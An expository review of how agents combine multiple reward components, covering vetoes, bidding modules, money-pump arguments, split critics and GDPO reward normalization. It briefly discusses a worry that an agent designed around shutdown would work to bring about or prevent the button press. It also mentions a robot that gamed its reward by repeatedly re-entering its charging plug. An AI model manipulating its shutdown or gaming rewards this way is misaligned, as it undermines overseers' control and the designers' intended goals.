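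Wentworth later argued, with David Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), that the rule has a worse fault: a committee with vetoes can do better by its own standards if its members agree in advance to waive some vetoes. Suppose the animal starts half its days at the old field and half at the stream, and each day it gets one offer, equally likely to be the stream or the improved field. With every veto in force, it ends a quarter of its days at the old field, a quarter at the improved field and half at the stream. If the members waive their vetoes on moving from the old field to the stream and from the stream to the improved field, it ends half its days at the improved field and half at the stream. The average for food rises from 5.25 to 5.5, for water from 4.25 to 4.5, and for safety from 3.75 to 4.

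In this case the two waivers balance, so the animal spends as many days at the stream as before. When they don't, Wentworth and Lorell have the committee waive each veto only with some probability, chosen to restore the balance. The argument assumes that the members expect the same offers, which is easy to satisfy in a single animal but harder in a group of people. Something must also set the terms in advance, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest a designer or evolution could do this. The resulting animal ranks the improved field above the stream and the stream above the old field, and a single score can represent this ranking. So an agent can use unanimity without a single scale, but it then has a reason to adopt one.

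### Modules that bid

Instead of comparing options, an agent can have its modules compete for control of the body. In Humphrys, in *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot*, each module learns its own Q-values from its own rewards, suggests the action it rates highest and attaches a bid, $W_i$. The body carries out the suggestion with the highest bid. Every module that lost then adjusts its bid by the rule

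$$W_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,W_i + \alpha\Big[Q_i(x,a_i) - \big(r_i + \gamma \max_b Q_i(y,b)\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is the state, $a_i$ the action that the module suggested, $y$ the state that followed and $\alpha$ the learning rate. The bracket is the shortfall, meaning what the module predicted from its own suggestion minus what it got when the body did something else. Humphrys calls the method W-learning.

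Suppose the animal has separate modules for food, water and safety. It starts in the burrow with all bids at zero and, for simplicity, sets each losing module's bid to that module's latest shortfall. In the burrow, the food module falls 8 short of its best option and the water module falls 7 short. Food now has the highest bid, so the animal goes to the field. There, the water and safety modules each fall 6 short. Both bids are below food's 8, so the animal keeps going to the field.

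*Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1996) describes W-learning as minimizing the worst unhappiness and compares it with other ways of using the same numbers. By that standard the field and the stream tie, since each leaves some module 6 short, and the field won only because starting in the burrow raised the food module's bid. If the module with the highest single prediction wins, the animal stays in the burrow because of safety's prediction of 9. If the animal maximizes the total of the three predictions, it goes to the stream, which totals 13, compared with 12 for the field and 9 for the burrow.

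Bids depend on a common scale, so a designer who uses them has to decide how much food is worth how much safety, just as with a weighted sum. If we multiply all the safety predictions by 10, the safety module falls 60 short at the field and outbids everything else, so the animal stays in the burrow. Similarly, in Humphrys's simulated house robot, if the module for following walls gets a reward of 1 and every other module gets 0.001, the robot spends its time standing still beside a wall. Priority orders and unanimity need no decision about relative worth, and changing the units of one component doesn't affect their choices, as long as any threshold or tolerance is converted too.

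But the bids measure how much each module stands to lose, not how good each option is, and the body only ever does what some module suggests. Suppose there is also a thicket beside a pond, at (6, 6, 7). It is a good compromise, and with the hungry weights from earlier it would score 6.2 against the field's 5.6. However, it is no module's favorite, so no module suggests it and the animal never goes there. Yet the thicket wins whenever the animal must choose between it and just one other place. Against the field, for example, the water module would lose 5 if the animal went to the field, while the food module would lose only 2 if it went to the thicket. No fixed score can put the thicket above each of the other places and still leave it unchosen when all four are available.

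Humphrys's house robot had eight modules, for jobs such as picking up dirt, following strangers and putting out fires. It averaged 13.446 points per 100 steps, against 8.612 for a hand-written program that strictly put fire first, then people, then dirt. The modules also had far less to learn, because none had to handle more than 30 states, while the robot's world had 1.2 million.

The comparison is less favorable to bidding than it looks, because Humphrys used a genetic algorithm to find rewards for the modules that would do well on the overall score. That score had therefore determined how strongly each module could bid before the robot moved. The score was also hard to design. In the original version, the robot earned a point each time it arrived at its charging plug, and the algorithm produced a robot that jumped in and out of the plug non-stop.

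Rodney Brooks's mobile robots of the late 1980s also worked without bids. *Important Sources* (2013), a blog post on common currency claims, describes how he built them in layers, each linking sensors to movement without a central system. One layer steered the robot away from obstacles. Another, added later, sent the robot toward distant places by putting its own commands into the first layer's motor controls. The second layer had no information about obstacles, but when one made the robot veer off, it detected the lost progress and sent new commands. Brooks held that nothing in such a robot needs to represent its goals or choose among them.

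An animal built this way might have one layer that turns it back from any place with safety below 4 and another that steers it toward the most food. It would set off for the field, turn back at the edge and set off again. Unless another layer detected that it was making no progress, it would never reach the stream, whereas a threshold rule would have sent it there directly.

Kaye and Spurrett (2016), in *Robots in casinos*, argue that Brooks's view conflicts with the claim that efficient choice requires a common currency, if his notion of intelligence includes choosing efficiently. Like the bacterium with two sensors, Brooks's robots pursue several goals without an internal scale for comparing them. But the animal at the edge of the field is a reason to doubt that such agents can also choose efficiently among many options.

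### Random picking and the money pump

An agent with incomplete preferences can also drop every option that some other option beats and pick at random from the rest. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls the general form the Maximization Rule, under which an agent may choose an option if and only if no available option is preferred to it. None of the three places beats another on every component, so the animal goes to each a third of the time.

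The scores can also come from different weightings of the components. Suppose the animal counts one place as better than another only if it scores higher under both the hungry weights and the thirsty weights. The field scores 5.6 to the burrow's 1.8 under the hungry weights and 2.8 to 1.8 under the thirsty weights, so the animal rules out the burrow. The field scores higher than the stream under the hungry weights but lower under the thirsty weights, so the animal picks between those two at random.

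The usual objection to this kind of agent is that its choices can leave it worse off by its own standards. Suppose the animal is at the improved field, (9, 2, 4), and can either stay or move to a place where it must choose between the stream and the old field, (8, 1, 3). The stream neither beats nor is beaten by either field, so the animal may move and then pick the old field, which has less food, water and safety than the field it left. If it flips a fair coin at each step, this happens a quarter of the time.

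The animal may equally well end up at the stream, so a trader could not rely on this to exploit it, as Gustafsson accepts. But he argues that the sequence of choices is irrational, so if the agent's preferences and beliefs are rational, at least one of the choices must be irrational. It can't be the second choice, because by then the improved field is gone and only the options still open should matter, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. So it must be the first. An agent with incomplete preferences should therefore not move on when doing so might leave it worse off and couldn't leave it better off.

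Gustafsson then uses this caution against the agent. The animal is at the improved field and gets four offers in order, all of which it knows in advance. Accepting any offer ends the series.

1. The old field, (8, 1, 3).
2. An overgrazed field, (7, 0, 2).
3. The stream, (2, 7, 4).
4. A muddy stream, (1, 6, 3).

The animal reasons backward from the last offer, where it might take the muddy stream or keep the improved field, since neither beats the other. At the third offer, refusing the stream might leave it with the muddy stream, which is worse, and couldn't get it anything better, so it cautiously accepts. At the second offer, it is therefore choosing between the overgrazed field and the stream, and might take either. At the first offer, refusing the old field might leave it with the overgrazed field, which is worse, and couldn't get it anything better. So it accepts the old field, though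 it could have kept the improved one by refusing all four offers. Unlike in the coin-tossing case, this outcome doesn't depend on luck.

Thornley replies that the agent can follow a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. An animal that has refused the stream will not accept the muddy stream, so refusing the third offer is no longer risky. An animal that has refused the old field will not accept the overgrazed one, so refusing the first offer isn't risky either. Thornley argues that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can reason backward from them.

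The policy breaks Decision-Tree Separability, since it makes the animal's choice depend on options that are no longer open. Gustafsson treats these options as sunk costs. But Thornley is asking whether advanced artificial agents will in fact have complete preferences, and an agent that can remember which options it refused has a good reason to use that memory. On that question Thornley has the better argument, because a designer can build an agent that ignores Gustafsson's principle even if rationality requires it.

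*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns this kind of reply into a general rule. It builds on *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015), which proposed that an agent should drop any option it likes less than another, and then any option it likes exactly as much as a dropped one. Petersen's agent applies this to whole plans, then follows any acceptable plan that was not worse than another available plan at any earlier point. Petersen proves that such an agent never follows a plan that is worse than another it could have followed, even under uncertainty, if it knows what decisions it may face.

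Wentworth objected in a comment that the agent then picks a plan at the start and behaves afterward as if its preferences were complete. Petersen had offered the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary. The disagreement matters because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. Wentworth worries that such a system would pick a plan in which someone presses the shutdown button, or one in which nobody does, and then work to make that happen.

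### What an observer could see

The rules differ in what they would show to someone who can watch the animal's choices but not its insides.

| Rule | Where the animal goes | What no fixed score could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of at least 4, then most food | Stream | Nothing |
| Priority order with a tolerance of 5 | Stream | Goes to the field instead if the burrow floods |
| Unanimity | Stays where it is | Takes any tiny gain that costs nothing, but won't swap the stream for either field or either field for the stream |
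| Highest bid | Field, after starting in the burrow | Never goes to the thicket when all four places are open, though the thicket wins every pair |
| Random picking | Each place a third of the time | Picks the improved field over the stream no more often than it picked the old field |

Testing for random picking takes many trials, because an agent with a single score and some noise in its choices would also go to the field on some days and to the stream on others. Improving the field would make that agent go there more often, whereas an agent with a preferential gap would still divide its days equally. If the agent follows Thornley's policy or Petersen's rule, the tester would also have to reset it before each trial, because its memory of earlier choices within a run can make it look as if it had a fixed ranking.

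People show some of these signs. Gerasimou's *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (2012) uses incomplete preferences to explain why people stick with what they have, put off choosing, and favor an option more when someone adds a clearly worse version of it. In his model, a person picks an option that no other option beats and that beats at least one other. Given only the improved field and the stream, the person has no reason to pick either. If the old field is also available, the improved field beats something and the stream doesn't, so the person goes to the improved field. If each place had a fixed score, adding the old field would not change how the improved field and the stream compare.

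The threshold rule leaves no such sign, because some score always fits its choices over finitely many options. An observer would have to look at what information the animal uses. An animal that requires safety of at least 4 can reject the field without finding out how much food is there, whereas an animal that computes a weighted sum usually needs all nine predictions.

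## Combining values during learning, and what happens to credit assignment

An animal that chooses by a weighted sum needs all nine predictions only if it learned about food, water and safety separately. It could instead have combined the three rewards as it received them and learned a single total for each place. Whether the two methods lead to different choices depends on how the animal learns and what each prediction assumes about the animal's later behavior.

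### Adding before or after

With fixed weights and a given policy $\pi$, the weighted component Q-values add up to the Q-value of the merged reward, and the proof takes one line. Write $r_{i,t}$ for the reward on component $i$ that arrives $t$ steps after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Then

$$Q_w(s,a) = E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i r_{i,t}\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s,a).$$

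The middle step regroups the rewards by component, and it holds even if the components are correlated. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) include this proof in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* and point out that each component can be any function of the state, as long as the components are added at the end.

For example, an animal gets 2 food and 1 safety in its first hour and 4 food and 3 safety in its second. Food has a weight of 0.6, safety has a weight of 0.4, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. If the animal merges the rewards first, the hourly rewards are 1.6 and 3.6, and their discounted sum is 1.6 + 1.8 = 3.4. If it keeps them separate, the value of food is 2 + 2 = 4 and the value of safety is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The weighted sum, 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2.5, is also 3.4.

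Prediction errors add up in the same way. Each component has its own error, $\delta_i = r_i + \gamma V_i(s') - V_i(s)$, and if the total prediction is $V = \sum_i w_i V_i$, then

$$\sum_i w_i \delta_i = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) = \delta.$$

If two animals store their predictions in tables, start from matching entries and correct them by the same fraction of the error, their totals agree after every trip, including the early trips when both are badly wrong. The same is true of a linear critic, which multiplies features by learned coefficients, if every component uses all the features. Separate errors can change the totals only when these conditions don't hold, for example when the components use different inputs or the critic is a neural network whose outputs share internal parameters.

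### Byrnes's vector critic

In 2021 Byrnes proposed a design for advanced AI systems that relies on this identity. The reward arrives as a list, and the critic predicts each component separately and corrects each prediction with its own error. The agent adds up the predictions to compare options and adds up the errors to train the policy. Byrnes noted that none of this changes the agent's behavior. He wanted the separate predictions for inspection and for quick changes of priority, two benefits he also raised in his comment on Smith's paper.

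He gave two reasons for combining values at all. The first is that comparing plans takes a single number, though majority counts and priority orders put this assumption in doubt. The second is that the policy has to learn which of the astronomically many actions and plans an agent could think of are worth considering. It does this by making each one more or less likely to come up, and because a likelihood is one number, learning has to raise or lower it by one amount.

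The second reason is better. If a policy assigns one probability to each option, every update must make a single change to that probability. But that change need not be a fixed weighted sum of the component errors, and some of the methods described later vary the weights between updates.

An agent could also learn a separate policy for each component. Byrnes rejected this because he thinks that in a brain-like system the part that comes up with ideas is far larger than the part that evaluates them, so having several copies of it would multiply the resources the whole system needs. He also saw no obvious way to blend the copies. A critic with 20 outputs needs perhaps a few percent more resources than a critic with one. He guessed that the separate outputs would also make the critic more accurate by giving it a hint about how the reward works. Researchers have tested this claimed credit-assignment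 benefit in several kinds of agent.

### Which prediction was wrong

Suppose the animal expects 8 food and 3 safety at the field, and a trip there brings 5 food and 6 safety. If the two components count equally, the errors of −3 and +3 cancel. An animal that stores only the total learns nothing, because it expected 11 and got 11, while an animal with separate predictions corrects both.

At the same field the next day, this makes no difference to the total. If the second animal corrects by half the error, it predicts 6.5 food and 4.5 safety, which is still 11. The difference matters when an animal applies what it learned in one place to another. If there was less food because of a drought, and more safety because the hawks had left, the second animal can learn to expect less food at every dry field and more safety wherever there are no hawks. To do so, it must connect the food error to rain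 and the safety error to hawks, which is easier when the errors are separate.

*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) gives an example in which a bunny, some food and a wolf each occupy one of 25 squares. A single table needs predictions for all 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 arrangements. If one module learns about the bunny and the food, and another about the bunny and the wolf, each needs predictions for only 625 arrangements, or 1,250 in total. When the wolf catches the bunny, the wolf module corrects a prediction that applies wherever the food is, while the single table corrects its prediction for only one of the food's 25 possible positions.

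But leaving out inputs can make a module's predictions less accurate. The bunny runs from the wolf, so how soon it will eat depends partly on where the wolf is. A food module that receives no information about the wolf can only learn an average over the wolf's positions, and the identity no longer guarantees that the modules' predictions add up to the right total. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation*, a 2026 paper on a robot whose critic predicts task success and grasping separately, says that splitting helps when each component of the reward depends on only a few features of the situation, and mostly on different ones.

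### Predictions that assume control

The identity also requires every component to predict what will happen under the same policy. Ordinary Q-learning, the most common way to learn Q-values, breaks this requirement when each component has its own learner, because each learner computes its values as if the agent will next take the action that is best for that component alone.

For example, an agent might have two equally weighted reward components and no discounting. It can settle, which gives rewards of (6, 6) and ends the episode, or go on, which leads to a choice between (10, 0) and (0, 10).

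| Option | Component 1 | Component 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Go on, each component assuming its own best choice | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Go on, both components predicting the agent's actual choice | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With separate Q-learners, the predictions add up to 20 for going on and 12 for settling, so the agent goes on and gets 10. Each prediction is correct under its own assumption about the second choice, but the two assumptions can't both hold. If the components instead learn from what the agent actually does at the second choice, their predictions for going on add up to 10, and the agent settles for 12. In the table, the agent breaks the later tie in favor of component 1. If it tossed a coin, each component would predict 5, and the sum would still be 10.

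*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) proposed that each subagent learn Q-values from its own reward, while a central arbitrator takes the action with the highest sum. If the subagents learn with Sarsa, which uses the action the agent actually takes next, the agent as a whole learns the best policy. If each subagent uses Q-learning separately, the resulting policy is worse.

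*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) sets two learning targets for component $i$ side by side. In the notation used here, they are

$$r_i + \gamma \max_b Q_i(s', b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s', b^*), \quad \text{where } b^* = \arg\max_b \sum_j Q_j(s', b).$$

The left-hand target uses the next action with the highest value for that component, and the right-hand target uses the next action with the highest summed value. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues show in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* that the left-hand target tends to overestimate, because a sum of separate maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sum. The gap is largest where the components disagree.

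The mistake can stop an agent from acting at all. Suppose an animal is halfway between a meal worth 10 and a drink worth 10, and can have only one of them before the day ends. It can also wait a step, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. With the left-hand target, the food and water components each give waiting a value of 9, because each is computed as if its own reward comes next. Waiting scores 18 and eating scores 10, so the animal waits forever. Laroche and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between food and water, though here waiting scores higher than the other options because its total counts both the meal and the drink.

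Laroche and colleagues prove that, with the right-hand target, the component updates add up to the update of an ordinary Q-learner, provided that every component uses the full state. They warn that learning may never converge when the components use only parts of the state. In their simplified Pac-Man game, the left-hand target became very unstable once they added noise, whereas the right-hand target scored about as well and coped with the noise.

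An agent can also avoid the problem by never adding the predictions. Simpkins and Isbell give the bunny an arbitrator that learns which module to follow in each state. It learns equally well whether the modules use Sarsa or Q-learning, and it keeps working when the wolf module's rewards are ten times larger, which makes the summing agent much worse. But the arbitrator needs its own reward, and Simpkins and Isbell decide how much eating matters compared with escaping when they set that reward at 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step.

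### Experiments with split critics

The best-known experiment, *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), used the target that can go wrong. It split the reward into parts, gave each part its own output, or head, on a neural network, and chose the action with the highest summed value. The researchers accepted a policy that would usually not be the best possible in exchange for predictions that are easier to learn.

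The small test by van Seijen and colleagues is more informative than their famous one. An agent on a 10 × 10 grid collected five fruits, placed at random among ten possible spots, and each spot had its own head. This split agent did clearly better than a deep Q-network, a standard agent that learns one set of Q-values, built on an identical network. In the split agent's best version, each head predicted how much fruit an agent moving at random would collect from its spot, instead of using a separate maximum. All the heads therefore assumed the same policy, so their sum was exactly the ordinary value of moving at random. The deep Q-network did worse with that target than with its usual one. So the same network learned the same kind of target better from ten errors, one per head, than from a single error, though the step size and discount were tuned separately for each method.

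The split agent improved further when each head received only the agent's position and the fruit at its own spot. The deep Q-network got worse with the same restricted connections because it had no separate errors to send along them.

In the famous result from the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, the split agent scored 25,304 points, against 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program. Much of its score probably came from what the designers built in. The agent received the position of every object, learned a separate predictor for each location in the maze, and multiplied the predictions by hand-set values such as 10 for a pellet and −1,000 for a ghost. A rival program given similar information about the objects' positions barely improved, but it lacked the separate predictors needed to use the other built-in knowledge.

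The agent's scalarization weights also failed partway through training. Its score rose to about 10,000 and then began to fall, because the predictions about ghosts had improved until they outweighed those for the few pellets left at the end of a level. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the points to a range from 0 to 1 and changing the ghost multiplier to −10.

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, tested an agent closer to the foraging animal. It moved around a grid with four resources and had to keep four internal levels near a target of 5 while each level slowly drained. One version used a single deep Q-network, and the other used four smaller ones, one for each need, and added up their Q-values. Both versions had about 1.09 million parameters.

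The single network needed a long period of random exploration to do well, while the modular agent matched or beat the best single networks with almost none. Halfway through the 30,000 steps, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one of the four levels at 20, a value that neither agent had encountered. The single network lost control of the other three levels and didn't clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, the later journal paper from the same project, extends the comparison to a variety of environments, and its results also favor modules.

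Dulberg and colleagues attribute the exploration result to competition between needs. When thirst determines where the body goes, the food module learns about places it would never have chosen. This is an advantage, but it comes from the variety of the agent's experience rather than better credit assignment.

The two versions also had slightly different rewards. If $d_i$ is the distance of level $i$ from its target, the single network's reward was the reduction in $\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^4}$, while the four modules' rewards add up to the reduction in $\sum_i d_i^2$. The two quantities are equal when only one need is unmet, but when all four levels start at 0.5, the first is 40.5 and the second is 81. Being thirsty therefore reduced the single network's reward for eating, but not the modules' reward. This could explain some of the difference in performance.

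MacGlashan and colleagues made the closest comparison, because they left the total reward unchanged. They modified soft actor-critic, which shifts its policy toward actions that the critic rates highly. They split the critic's output into one prediction for each reward component, then summed the predictions before training the policy. Across eight simulated control tasks, this simple version did significantly worse than ordinary soft actor-critic.

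One cause was applying soft actor-critic's safeguard against overestimation to each component separately. Soft actor-critic trains two critics and uses the lower prediction, because a policy trained to maximize predictions will favor actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose one critic predicts (5, 2) for an action and the other predicts (3, 4), so both totals are 7. Taking the lower number for each component gives (3, 2), a total of 5 that neither critic predicted. MacGlashan and colleagues instead used all the component predictions from whichever critic had the lower total.

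The other cause was interference. Because the components share most of the network, a change that improves one prediction can worsen another. This made the split critic perform worse than every other version on a simulated four-legged robot. The remedy was CAGrad, a training method that adjusts each update so that the component making the least progress still improves. With both changes, the split agent scored slightly higher overall than the ordinary one, though its scores varied more, and it did much better on a two-legged robot that has to cross obstacles. MacGlashan and colleagues had hoped only to match the original agent, and they make no strong claim about when splitting improves performance.

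So the hint Byrnes had in mind can help a critic, but learning several predictions in one network is also harder. Other recent results fit this. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), an image generator trained on three rewards scored higher on all three when the critic had a separate head for each. The robot-manipulation paper finds that splitting helps most when the bottleneck is estimating values, and less when the agent is still learning to interpret its observations.

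### Several rewards for one answer

Much current language model training uses no critic, so it shows how keeping reward components separate can affect the policy alone. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, computes an answer's advantage by applying the group normalization that Jiang and colleagues studied to its reward, with the standard deviation as the measure of spread. When there are several rewards, practitioners usually add them together before normalizing. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results.

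Suppose a model writes four answers, and each receives one reward for correctness and one for format. The rewards are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0).

| Answer | Rewards | Add, then normalize | Normalize, then add |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Second and third | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Fourth | (0, 0) | −1.50 | −1.37 |

If training adds the rewards before normalizing them, the first three answers get the same update because their totals are equal. If it normalizes each reward first, the only correct answer is reinforced more strongly than the two well-formatted ones. GDPO normalizes first, then rescales the sums across the whole batch of questions, which doesn't change their order within a group. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that adding first gives the same update to every mix of rewards with the same total, while normalizing first generally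 doesn't. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) uses GDPO for this reason. It trains a model to judge the safety of AI agents on three yes-or-no points, and many answers get only some of them right.

But the separate normalization works by changing the weights. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, GDPO still follows a single weighted sum, in which each reward's weight on a question is divided by that reward's standard deviation within the group. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.50 for correctness and 0.58 for format, so the weights are 2 and 1.73. Merging the rewards as $2r_1 + 1.73r_2$ at the start and subtracting the average would give exactly the right-hand column. GDPO is therefore early scalarization with weights that depend on how much each reward varies within the group.

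With four answers and yes-or-no rewards, the standard deviation is always 0.50 or 0.58 unless all the answers get the same reward, so the weights hardly vary. They vary more in larger groups. With 16 answers, the number Liu and colleagues used for mathematics, a reward counts about twice as much when one answer earns it as when half of them do.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the designer meant by the original weights. Olaleye and colleagues point out that if the weights represent how much each reward is worth, adding first is correct. In that case, the first three answers in the example are equally good, and giving them the same update loses nothing that matters. Normalizing first makes sense if the designer wants each reward to have a similar influence on training, whatever its scale or rarity.

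One of Liu and colleagues' examples doesn't work as they describe. Three answers each have a total reward of 1, the first two from one reward and the third from the other. They write that GDPO would give these answers nonzero advantages. But the normalized rewards are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which cancel when added with equal weights, so the policy learns nothing from this group under either method.

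Their experiments still favor GDPO over plain GRPO. On a test of calling software tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, against 76.3%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to solve mathematics problems in fewer words got 53.1% on the AIME competition problems with GDPO and 50.2% with GRPO, and went over the length limit on 0.2% of answers, against 2.1%. Before this training, it scored 55.4% but went over the limit on 85.6% of answers. In coding with three rewards, models trained with either method passed about the same share of tests, but those trained with GDPO gave shorter answers with fewer bugs.

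Later comparisons raise doubts about why GDPO helps. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained models of four sizes to write code with seven rewards. Averaged over four tests, GDPO was about level with GRPO at the three smaller sizes and 1.6 points ahead at the largest. The paper's own method beat both at every size, scoring 0.8 to 4.2 points above GRPO. It adds the rewards first and changes only the number by which the whole group's total is divided, so it would give the first three answers in the four-answer example the same update. This method should not have beaten GDPO if GRPO's main problem were its failure to tell such answers apart.

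Removing the correlations between rewards can train the model against one of them. Olaleye and colleagues tested a method that does this first, so that variation the rewards share counts only once. It beat GDPO on training reward in all ten paired runs with three or four rewards, but the gain did not carry over to accuracy on new problems. With two rewards that almost always agree, weighted 1 and 0.3, the method's effective weights become 2.94 and −2.01, so a correct answer in the wrong format gets a higher advantage than a correct answer in the right one. In a mathematics run with rewards like these, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

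### What reaches the policy

In Byrnes's design, and in most of the agents with split critics, the separate errors reach only the critic. When a trip to the field brings 3 less food and 3 more safety than the animal predicted, the critic corrects both predictions, but the policy receives a total error of zero and does not change. This is correct if the weights are right, since the trip was as good as expected overall. The policy benefits from the split only indirectly, through more accurate totals from a better critic. The size of that benefit depends on how poor a single critic would have been, which may be why the gains were large on the fruit grid and small on average across MacGlashan and colleagues' control tasks.

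Some designs let the components affect the policy more directly by changing the component weights during training. MacGlashan and colleagues' two-legged robot often learned early on to stand still, because it discovered the penalty for falling before the reward for walking. They saw in the critic's outputs that it predicted almost no reward from moving forward. They started the weight on falling at 0.01 and raised it gradually to 1, and the robot made significantly more progress early in training.

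*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* adjusts the balance between reward components at every update. The method first computes how each component would change the policy's parameters. Suppose safety has priority and would change two parameters by (1, 0), while food would change them by (−1, 2). Adding the two gives (0, 2), so safety gains nothing. The method removes the part of food's change that works against safety, leaving (0, 2), and adds safety's (1, 0) to get (1, 2). Counting safety twice in an ordinary sum gives the same result here. The policy still moves in one direction, but an agent that had merged its rewards could not have detected the conflict.

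The policy can also have separate parts, such as one for the legs and one for the jaw, and each part can then get credit for its own effects. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) splits the critic by the parts of the action, whereas the other designs split it by the parts of the reward. In its test task, one part of the action produces swings of ±1, while a signal of only −0.1 applies to the rest. With one advantage for the whole action, the swings obscure the weak signal, and the agent scored about 15 within its training budget. Agents with split critics scored about 80. Splitting the reward would not separate credit between the parts of the action by itself, because a food error doesn't show whether the legs or the jaw caused it.

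Separate errors could also help with temporal credit if the agent fades the credit for each at a different rate before adding them. Thirst eases soon after drinking, whereas bad berries can take hours to cause illness. If credit is multiplied by 0.5 per step for water and 0.9 for health, an action gets 12.5% of a water error that comes three steps later, but 73% of a health error. An agent with one merged error has to use a single rate for both. Each component's credit would still depend only on recency. To do better, the critic must have learned to predict illness from what the animal ate and drank.

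## Combining values at the moment of choice, and changing the weights without relearning

Separate errors and separate rates of fading help an agent only while it is learning. If the agent keeps its separate predictions afterward, it can combine them each time it acts, using weights that can change from one action to the next.

To act, the agent multiplies each stored Q-value by its component's current weight, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. It then discards the totals. With three actions and three components, this takes nine multiplications.

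Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* with an agent that stops at a café on its way from home to the office. One route has a length of 4, and its café rates 3 for coffee and 5 for food. On a day when the agent has already eaten, its weights are −1.5 for distance, 1 for coffee and 0 for food, so the route is worth −6 + 3 + 0 = −3. On a hungry day the weight on food rises to 1, and the same route is worth −6 + 3 + 5 = 2. The agent can calculate the new value without walking the route again, but only if it kept the food rating while the weight on food was 0.

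### When a reward disappears

Byrnes explains the appeal of this with a thought experiment in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, the 2021 essay in which he proposed the vector critic. An alien removes a person's desire to be admired by the people they look up to. Byrnes expects the person's behavior to change slowly. The person tells a joke, everyone laughs, and the person feels nothing. After a few more jokes like that, the person stops telling them, and may later stop seeking out the company. Habits linked less directly to admiration last longer. Someone who became a football fan to fit in with friends might keep watching for months.

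The delay comes from how agents correct stored totals. Suppose a four-step routine used to end in admiration worth 10, and the person predicts 10 at every step. Assume there is no discounting and each error corrects a prediction in full. Once admiration is worth nothing, the first run through the routine corrects only the prediction at the last step, because the outcome differs from the person's expectation only there. The second run corrects the step before it, and so on backward, so the person still starts the fourth run expecting 10. A learning rule that gives earlier steps a fading share of each error would shorten the delay, but the person would still need at least one disappointing run.

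With a separate prediction for admiration, each of the four steps has a 10 in that column. Setting the weight on admiration to 0 removes it from all four totals at once, and from the total for watching football, however many steps separate the football from the admiration. Byrnes wants this for AI systems whose designers discover that they were wrong to include some component of the reward. He compares it to a car, whose wheels have to turn as soon as the driver turns the steering wheel.

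A commenter on the essay replied that the slow change is a feature of model-free learning, in which an agent stores values but no model of how the world works. A model-based agent has such a model, so it can imagine the consequences of a plan, see that plans ending in admiration no longer lead to anything it wants, and change its behavior immediately. The commenter added that psychologists test for this difference by changing the reward at the end of a maze. A mouse that has to reach the end several times before it behaves differently is probably model-free. Byrnes did not entirely agree, because he thinks both terms cover many different algorithms.

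Late scalarization of stored values isn't the only way to adapt quickly, since an agent can also plan with a model of the world. To adapt at once, though, the planner has to predict each kind of outcome separately, such as food, water or admiration, and then apply its current weights. If its model records only that a left turn brings a reward of 5.6, planning won't help, and the agent has the same problem as an animal that stores only the total values it learned while hungry. A planner that can adapt at once is therefore also a vector-valued evaluator, but it computes its values by simulating outcomes instead of looking them up.

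Imagining takes more computation. An agent with three choices at each of ten steps has 59,049 routes to consider, and Barreto, Hou and colleagues point out that an accurate model of a complex world can be very hard to build. They present stored component predictions as a compromise between the two methods. Rats can also adapt at once. When they suddenly lack salt, they are drawn to a taste they had always avoided, but the speed alone doesn't show which method they use.

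### The gate

The compromise has a serious limit. Suppose an animal can start each day by either going through a gate or drinking from a puddle. Beyond the gate are a food patch and a stream, and the animal has time for only one.

| First move | Second move | Food | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Food patch | 8 | 0 |
| Gate | Stream | 0 | 7 |
| Puddle | None | 0 | 2 |

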